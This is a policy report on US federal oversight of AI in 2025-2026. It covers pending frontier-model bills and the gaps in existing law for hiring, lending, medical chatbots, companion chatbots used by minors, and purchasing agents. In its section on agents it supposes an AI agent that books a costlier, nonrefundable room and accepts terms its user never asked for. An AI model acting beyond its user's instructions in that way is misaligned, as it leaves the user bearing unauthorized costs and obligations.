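# Federal oversight of large language models and other complex AI uses: the gaps a US national framework would need to fill

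## How the federal government regulates AI today

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Federal agencies regulate AI when it is used in an activity that Congress has already placed under their authority. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that reads medical scans, and bank regulators apply lending law to the models that score loan applicants. These rules are sector-specific, meaning that Congress or an agency wrote them for one activity, and they apply whether or not a company uses AI.

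Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, stated the principle behind this arrangement at a hearing in September 2025. "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," he said, according to the committee's printed record, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). The principle covers fraud, discrimination in lending and the sale of unsafe medical devices, among other conduct. It helps less with conduct that no law addresses, such as training a model that turns out to be able to break into computer networks.

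### General models and the companies behind them

Most software that federal regulators have dealt with does one job. For example, a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans takes one kind of input, gives one kind of output and serves a purpose its maker has declared. A regulator can ask for its results on scans with known diagnoses, count the missed strokes and false alarms, and decide whether the error rate is acceptable for that purpose.

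Developers make a large language model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to make better predictions more likely. Further training, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

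Nobody specifies in advance everything a large language model will be able to do. Developers discover some of its abilities by testing it, and users discover more after release. The same model can summarize a patient's record, draft a letter refusing a loan and look for security flaws in someone else's software. Once connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, it can also carry out a long task without a person approving each step. Here, "complex AI use" means a use in which a general model acts in several steps, through tools or other models, or across sectors, so that no single existing rule covers all of it.

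The regulator's usual method is hard to apply to a general model, because an error rate has to be measured against a purpose and a general model has no single purpose. Responsibility is also split between the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. A hospital chain is a deployer if it buys access to a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and builds a records assistant on it. The hospital chain can test the assistant on its own records, but it cannot inspect the training data, and the assistant's behavior may change when the developer replaces the underlying model. Some companies are both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

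Sector-specific rules tend to apply to the company that lends, hires or treats patients, which is usually the deployer. They seldom apply to a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without a public release.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the top of current capability. Capability is hard to define in law, so most US texts instead set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models, counts the original training run together with any later substantial modification. It defines a "frontier developer" as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or started to. A processor performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need about 3,200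 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand of them at full speed would need just under four months.

### How an agency gets its power

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it by statute. The regulation of medical devices follows the usual sequence. Congress gave the FDA authority over devices in 1938, and in 1976 it added the power to review riskier ones before sale. The agency fills in the details through rules. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. Its staff then inspect factories and records. If they find a violation, the agency can use the remedies in the statute, such as seizure, a court injunction or a mandatory recall.

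A company can sue an agency that it believes has exceeded its statutory authority, and recent Supreme Court decisions have improved the company's chances of winning. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress before claiming power over questions of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a statute about deceptive advertising, for example, would therefore have a weak legal case.

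An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. The President can use one to tell agencies how to apply powers they already hold, set terms for the government's own purchases of AI, reorganize offices, and commission studies. An order cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld, place new duties on private companies unless a statute allows it, spend money Congress has not appropriated, or repeal a state law. The next President can revoke the order on the first day in office.

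Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, acknowledged these limits at the September 2025 hearing, saying there was "only so much that the Executive Branch can do on its own." He pointed to President Trump's first AI order, of February 2019, and to the National AI Initiative Act, with which Congress wrote many of the order's activities into law the following year. His other example was a drone program that Trump created by presidential directive in his first term, which produced the flight data that the Federal Aviation Administration needed for a rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. That program could lead to a rule because Congress had long before given the agency authority over aircraft and airspace, but an order on frontier models has no equivalent statute to build on.

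Funding is another limit. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order that sought to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing advanced models, as a standing evaluator. CAISI has no funding for this role without congressional approval, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. A House draft from the same week would allocate $300 million.

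### Federal AI policy since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first federal attempt to regulate frontier developers directly. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report the training and the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reporting regular, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, said at the September hearing that many had feared the order would suffocate innovation in startups. Later bills adopted the order's 10^26 threshold.

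Trump's own program, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, concentrated on removing obstacles to AI development, building data centers and exporting American technology. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. The order could not cancel state laws, so in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a national standard that would displace many of them. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption.

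The states' experience has also narrowed the range of designs under consideration. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state proposals had won little support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it kept from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, policymakers in Washington had argued mainly about whether state laws burdened innovation. Afterwards they also argued about whether the federal government should test the most capable models and be able to stop one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, places several of the results in the first days of June: the new executive order, OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, meetings between its chief executive, Sam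 Altman, and congressional leaders, and a bipartisan House draft.

Not everyone joined the shift. By September, after further warnings from the industry, Trump was calling the issue a "hoax." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He has a point about fraud and computer break-ins, which criminal law covers, but the proposals in Congress mostly concern what the government may require of developers before such harm occurs.

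### The proposals before Congress

Congress has passed very little AI legislation. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of bills kept by the law firm Steptoe, listed only one enacted law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. A few other bills had passed one chamber, including a children's online safety package in the House and a Senate bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. None of the frontier-model bills on the list had advanced beyond introduction.

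Work in the House began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft covered subjects from catastrophic risks to education and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have suspended state laws for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Legal researchers at LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it as written, because they wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

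After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors took the parts that concern the Commerce Department, narrowed the preemption, and tightened the auditing and reporting provisions, as Capitol Releases describes. The result was the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, endorsed the bill. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a rival House outline the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

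In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Cruz have been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The talks touched on a duty of care for developers (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026) and a power to block unsafe models combined with preemption (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In early September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still rated this effort the most likely route to action in 2026. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck," meaning that a committee would have to amend and vote on a bill between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

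The table also includes two proposals from opposite ends of the debate. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. After safety advocates criticized it, the company said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI, a plan that Reason criticized in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

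| Proposal | Author | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R-CA) and Trahan (D-MA) | June 2026 | Discussion draft; its Commerce Department provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors | July 23, 2026 | Introduced; referred to House Energy and Commerce |
| Updated FRONTIER Act | Trahan | November 19, 2026 | Summary released; bill text to follow |
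| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT) and Beyer (D-VA) | November 19, 2026 | Outline |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Sens. Thune (R-SD), Cruz (R-TX) and Klobuchar (D-MN) | Talks during 2026 | No agreed bill; at a standstill in late September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R-MO) and Blumenthal (D-CT) | September 2025 | Introduced; sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026 |
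| Cantwell framework | Sen. Cantwell (D-WA) | October 2026 | Policy framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Published by Politico, October 16, 2026 | Company draft; clause on state laws under revision |
| *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* | OpenAI | June 2, 2026 | Company blueprint |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Casar (D-TX) | September 2026 | Introduced |

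Several bills each address one part of the problem. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has one on incident reporting (H.R. 9477) and another, with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, that would require developers to be able to shut a model down (H.R. 9917). Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems (S. 2937). Cruz's Sandbox Act would instead let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstruct their use of AI.

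The introduced bills will lapse if they have not become law by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors may introduce the same text again, but it starts over with a new number and a new referral to committee.

Control of the Senate passes to the Democrats at the same time. Thune will no longer decide what reaches the floor, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, which would have to approve a bill like his. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, is next in line to chair it. She did not take part in the Cruz–Klobuchar talks in September. In a floor speech that month, she called for strong federal standards with independent testing, and she has opposed preemption where the federal standard is too weak. Her October framework therefore becomes a more likely starting point for a committee bill than the unfinished Cruz–Klobuchar text.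 Democrats who share her view have little reason to accept broad preemption in the last weeks of 2026, because they can expect better terms in January.

The new majority will have less influence over what becomes law. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so a frontier-model bill will still need Republican support. The President, who has said that AI requires no guardrail but himself, must also sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override his veto.

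## Everyday and multi-step AI uses: where existing federal law stops

The leading proposals for a national framework focus on frontier models, but most people encounter AI in ordinary settings such as a résumé screen, a loan application or a question about a rash. To decide whether a framework should cover these uses, its drafters need to know how federal law already treats them. A "gap" in that law can mean several things. Congress may never have addressed an activity. A statute may bind a hospital that uses a model but not the company that trained it. Or an agency may have stopped enforcing a statute that already covers the case, a problem that a new AI law would do little to fix.

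### Five questions to ask of any AI use

Separating these meanings takes five questions, and a "no" to each calls for a different repair.

1. Coverage: does a federal statute apply to the activity? If none does, no agency has anything to enforce, and only Congress can fill the gap.
2. Reach: does the statute apply to the developer, or only to the deployer? If only to the deployer, Congress can extend the duty to the developer or require it to give deployers the information they need.
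3. Timing: can the agency act before anyone is harmed? An agency that can only sue afterwards would need the power to review products or to write rules that apply in advance.
4. Information: can the agency obtain the model, its logs and its test results? If not, the repair is a duty to keep records and a power to demand them.
5. Enforcement: does the agency have the staff and the will to use its powers? New powers do not help if it lacks either. Congress can provide money and oversight, or let someone else enforce the law, such as state attorneys general or the people harmed.

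Where existing federal law stops depends on what kind of rule is in force. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down, and an agency normally needs a new rulemaking to change a regulation. Guidance is an agency's nonbinding advice on how it reads the law, and the agency can withdraw it in a day. Federal agencies rewrote or withdrew a good deal of their regulation and guidance in 2025 and 2026, so several AI uses have lost their most practical rules even though the underlying statutes have not changed.

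### A hiring screen

If an employer uses a language model to score 2,000 applicants' résumés, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers the resulting decisions just as it would if a manager had read the résumés. The act bans both disparate treatment (intentional discrimination) and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice screens out one group at a higher rate and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Disparate impact matters more for AI because a model that has learned to favor résumés like those of past hires has no provable intent to discriminate.

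Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a screen passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, for example, women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, which is below that threshold. The calculation requires only a list of applicants and results, so it works even on a model that nobody can interpret.

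The statute applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and does not mention software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant proceed in July 2024 with a suit against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A company that develops the general model used in such software is one step further removed from the employer.

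The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, cannot review hiring software before an employer uses it. It investigates after someone files a charge and can then subpoena records. Applicants often do not know that software rejected them, which makes a charge less likely.

The largest change has been in enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to move away from disparate impact. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order extends to dropping lawsuits, ending investigations and modifying existing settlements. The news site 2LT reported that in September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close every pending complaint based solely on disparate impact. The commission's technical guidance on AI hiring tools is also gone from its website. The National Law Review found only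 a landing page with broken links and a video.

Further withdrawals followed in 2026. In June the Justice Department questioned in an opinion whether the EEOC's long-standing reading of the disparate-impact provisions is constitutional, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes. The commission's regulatory agenda, summarized by the law firm Ogletree, includes rescinding the Uniform Guidelines and ending the annual report in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Without that report, the commission would also lose data that can show a pattern before anyone complains. By October the White House was reviewing the proposal on the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

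Title VII still covers disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for it because liability will outlast the guidelines. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they lack the EEOC's resources and can usually demand an employer's records only once a lawsuit is under way. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that the old question of whether a test measures what the job requires applies well to machine-scored résumés. Her *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) calls civil rights law one of the few tools available until Congress acts. She has a fair point, but it also means that the main gap in hiring is in enforcement. The administration created that gap deliberately, and it would exist even if employers used no AI.

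### A credit denial

Lenders, unlike employers, must explain a rejection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for an "adverse action" such as a denial, and it makes no exception for models that are hard to interpret.

With a conventional scorecard, the lender can calculate which factors lowered the applicant's score the most. A language model that reads bank statements and returns a recommendation does not provide this breakdown. The lender can prompt the model to explain its recommendation, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not match the information in the statements that produced the recommendation. The duty to explain therefore pressures lenders to keep such models out of the final decision or to build a system whose reasons they can verify.

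The rules on discrimination have weakened. Regulation B, through which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies ECOA, had recognized disparate impact in lending since 1977 under the name "effects test." A final rule removed the test on July 21, 2026. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added restrictions on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). It did not change the duty to give reasons. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in practice and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Such evidence will be scarce when a model made the recommendation.

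Consumer advocates dispute the bureau's reading of the statute. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* contends that this reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. A court could agree, since judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

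Bank regulators have unusually good access to information. Their examiners can ask a bank for its models and test results without waiting for a complaint, and the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine services that outside companies perform for banks. Whether the Act covers the developer of a general model probably depends on what the bank has bought from that developer.

Federal bank regulators have so far declined to tell banks what they expect of language models. In April 2026 the three regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will rely on a model that is wrong or misused. The new guidance, announced in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers validation, monitoring and vendors' products, but it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in several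 steps. Banks that ignore the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The bulletin also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

A bank can therefore get federal advice on validating a statistical scorecard but not on validating the language model that might replace it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the fact that bankers must work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves. The regulators have promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, an early step toward new guidance. Nonbank lenders depend more on the CFPB, and in July 2025 Congress cut the cap on that agency's funding by nearly half.

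### A general chatbot that gives medical advice

The FDA can review a medical device before sale, demand test data and order a recall. No other agency in these five examples has powers as strong. The FDA can use them on a general chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a medical device.

Under the statute, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including administrative tools, patient records and products that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether a product counts as a device.

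Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or published studies. It must support a health professional's decision rather than make it, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk for a doctor to consider, but it intends to oversee software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

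The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. The first revision came out without public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of that size. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the revision would cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, though its text did not mention AI.

A chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exclusion for clinicians' software, so its regulatory status depends on its intended use. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and ask about test results. OpenAI states in the product's terms that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, as Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes. Anthropic's health product carries a similar disclaimer.

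The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the disclaimer should not determine whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA may infer intent from a product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot about their symptoms. The paper argues that if the company chooses not to block such questions, answering them is part of the product's intended use.

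This reading is plausible for a product with "Health" in its name. But it would be hard to limit to such products, because almost any general chatbot will discuss a symptom when asked. The FDA would then have to evaluate software with hundreds of millions of users under a system built for products with a stated purpose. It has not tried so far, and commercial chatbots remain outside its oversight in practice, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

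In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The agency is considering "competency" assessments modeled on how doctors qualify, which would combine benchmark tests with some confirmation in clinical use. It is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

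Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. This leaves the main question about general chatbots unanswered. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not address whether its proposals would need new legal authority. Binding policy may be years away. According to Covington, the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

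The FDA received hundreds of comments before the comment period closed in October, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported the agency's approach to risk but asked it not to extend the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance.

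The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI, a spokesperson for its parent department, Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive. That seems to conflict with a June announcement by UpDoc, whose diabetes software the FDA had cleared the previous December. UpDoc describes the product as the first cleared software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm sets the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The FDA may therefore not regard the language model as the part that makes the product a device, which would explain the apparent conflict. The case shows that a company can get a language model through review by giving it a narrow job, which a general chatbot does not have.

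### A companion chatbot used by a minor

No federal agency licenses companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The main federal law that applies is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

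A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers while knowing that it encourages self-harm has probably broken this law. A company that makes no such promise is harder to pursue, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to prove that the conversations caused or were likely to cause serious injury, that the child and the parents could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the injury outweighed the product's benefits. The FTC would have to prove this case by case, because no federal rule states what a chatbot must do when a 15-year-old mentions suicide.

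Section 5 of the FTC Act can apply to developers as well as deployers, and companies that offer AI companions are often both. It is less certain whether Section 5 applies to a developer when its customers cause the harm. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, but in December 2025 the commission, whose membership had changed, set the order aside.

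The FTC cannot require companies to get approval before launching a product. It can ask a court to stop a practice, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers. The FTC can write rules on unfair practices, but Congress has made the procedure so slow that it seldom does.

The agency has strong powers to gather information. It can demand documents from a company under investigation and order reports from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to report how they test and monitor companion chatbots used by children. It has since shown some willingness to act on AI, including in its 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

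The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service directed at children under 13, or one that knows it has such a user, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. A revised rule, most of which companies had to follow by April 2026, requires separate consent before a service gives a child's data to others for training AI. The FTC can seek fines for violations. But the act does not regulate what a chatbot tells a child, and it does not apply to teenagers.

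Several bills would add duties. Steptoe's tracker includes the KIDS Act, which passed the House on June 29, 2026. Among other things, it would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to an AI system and not a licensed professional. Two Senate bills, the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act, would require age checks. Disclosure alone would do little for a teenager who is attached to a companion chatbot despite knowing it is software.

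The FDA may also have a role, but its scrutiny depends on whether a company claims a medical purpose for its product. At a meeting of the agency's digital health advisers, panelists were reluctant to recommend a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for children without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns*. A company that sought to treat depression with such a chatbot would face that scrutiny, but a companion app that disclaims any medical purpose can have the same conversation with the same child without it. The FDA has authorized no AI device for mental health, yet more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Steptoe.

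### An agent that buys, contracts or files documents

A user might ask an AI agent to book a refundable hotel room for under $300. The agent might instead book a nonrefundable room for $900 and accept the seller's terms, including a clause that sends disputes to arbitration.

Under the E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. State law decides when an action is attributable. Legislators were thinking of automated ordering systems that followed fixed instructions. A language-model agent chooses its own steps and may do something its user did not ask for and its developer did not foresee. If it buys something the user did not request, the seller will argue that the user authorized the agent to buy, and will often have a good case.

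Payment law may not help the user either. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. But the regulation implementing the act generally treats a transfer as authorized if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it. The drafters had people in mind, and it is unsettled how the rule applies to software, so a user who gave an agent a debit card number might have no federal right to get the money back. Official filings also tend to leave the risk with the user. For example, a taxpayer signs a return under penalty of perjury, regardless of what tool prepared it.

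Federal law therefore covers parts of the transaction but barely regulates the agent itself. The FTC could act if a company falsely advertised that its agent respects spending limits. But no agency reviews such products in advance, and no general federal rule requires a developer to log what an agent did and on whose instructions, although a dispute over the hotel room would depend on that log. Private insurance does not fully cover these risks either. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found large gaps in standard policies. It also counted a 978 percent rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, which starts from a small base but suggests that such disputes are already occurring.

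### The five uses compared

| Use | Coverage | Reach | Timing | Information | Enforcement, late 2026 | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screen | Yes: Title VII | Employer; vendor's liability in litigation | After a charge | Subpoena after a charge | EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact | Enforcement |
| Credit denial | Yes: ECOA | Lender; some vendors to banks | Yes for banks, through examinations | Good for banks, weaker for other lenders | CFPB has dropped disparate impact; bank guidance omits generative AI | Enforcement, and guidance on language models |
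| Chatbot giving medical advice | Disputed: depends on intended use | Maker of the finished device | Yes, if it is a device | Yes, if it is a device | FDA leaves general chatbots alone | A clear decision on coverage |
| Companion chatbot and a minor | Partly: section 5, and data rules for under-13s | Yes, if its own conduct is unfair or deceptive | Little | Good | FTC active, case by case | A specific duty toward minors |
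| Agent that buys or files | In fragments | Uncertain | No | No duty to keep logs | No agency in charge | Rules on liability and records |

### Why general models fall between sectors

Sector-specific law assumes that someone can state in advance what a product is for, but the user of a general model decides that during the conversation. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* gives a clinical example. Within minutes, one chatbot can explain the words in a pathology report, estimate the chance that a cancer will return, and then recommend an operation. The law might treat the explanation as general information and the recommendation as the work of a medical device, even though the product and its declared purpose have not changed.

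This gives companies a reason to declare as little as possible. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* describes developers who disclaim medical advice in their terms of service while consumers use their assistants for diagnosis, which leaves consumers with nearly all the risk of error. The FDA acknowledges part of the problem in its discussion paper, noting that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on. But the FDA's authority covers only medical questions. If the patient next asks how to pay for an operation, that question falls under the CFPB, and neither agency oversees the whole conversation.

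A fault in a general model can also affect many firms at once. Suppose that 200 lenders use loan software built on the same model, and an update causes the model to misread the income of people who drive for ride-hailing services. If each lender wrongly denies ten applicants a month, the monthly total is 2,000, but an examiner at any one lender sees only ten. The lenders may not know that the model has changed, because companies that build on another firm's model can lack information about its updates, a problem that Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes for medical devices. The model's developer is best placed to notice the common cause and correct it, but lending law does not clearly require it to do either.

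Responsibility is harder to establish when several companies contribute to one result. A travel company's agent might use one developer's model to plan a trip, a second company's tool to search for hotels and a third company's service to pay. If the booking goes wrong, each company can blame another's component or the user's instructions. Contracts between the companies will divide some liability, but a consumer or regulator may need records from all of them to find out what happened.

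The FDA has floated a modest answer to the information problem. A developer could file confidential details of its model with the agency, and device makers could, with permission, refer to that file in their own applications. Device makers would then not each have to obtain the same information by contract, though they would remain responsible for the finished product. The weakness is that filing would be voluntary, so developers who prefer to stay out of medical regulation could decline.

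### The case that existing law suffices

Many policymakers and businesses believe that the government should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that the White House took this position in its March 2026 legislative framework, which asked Congress to rely on existing sector agencies and industry-led standards and not to create a new rulemaking body for AI.

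There is a serious case for relying on existing law. Harm depends on use, since an invented fact does little damage in a short story and a great deal in a prescription. Sector agencies understand their own fields, and courts have spent decades working out what discrimination and deception mean. A separate law for AI could hold a machine to a different standard from a person doing the same work, and its definitions might be out of date within a few years. Caution also means forgoing some benefits. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) quotes an estimate that widespread adoption of AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in health care. But that figure covers AI across the whole sector, so it does not show how much the country would lose if the FDA reviewed medical chatbots.

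The five examples partly support the argument. It holds up best for hiring and credit, where the statutes apply to AI without amendment. Even there, agencies have given up the legal theory best suited to finding bias in software. People who object to that decision should ask Congress to reverse it for all employers and lenders, because a rule limited to AI would leave the same bias lawful in a paper test. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the June 2026 House draft did not mention discrimination, which he attributes to Republican opposition. A framework for frontier models is therefore unlikely to settle the question.

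Existing law might be enough to oversee medical chatbots if the FDA chose to use it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders consider the agency's current powers flexible enough, while others want new authority or an entirely new approach, such as treating medical AI more like a health care provider than a device. Congress required the FDA to report on whether it needs more authority to monitor AI devices after they are in use.

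The argument is weaker for companion chatbots. Section 5 lets the FTC punish the worst conduct, but it does not specify what a company should do when a child is in danger. Congress could fix that by writing a duty for this one use, as it has done for children's data, without regulating models. Supporters of use-based regulation can accept such a law, and many House Republicans have voted for one.

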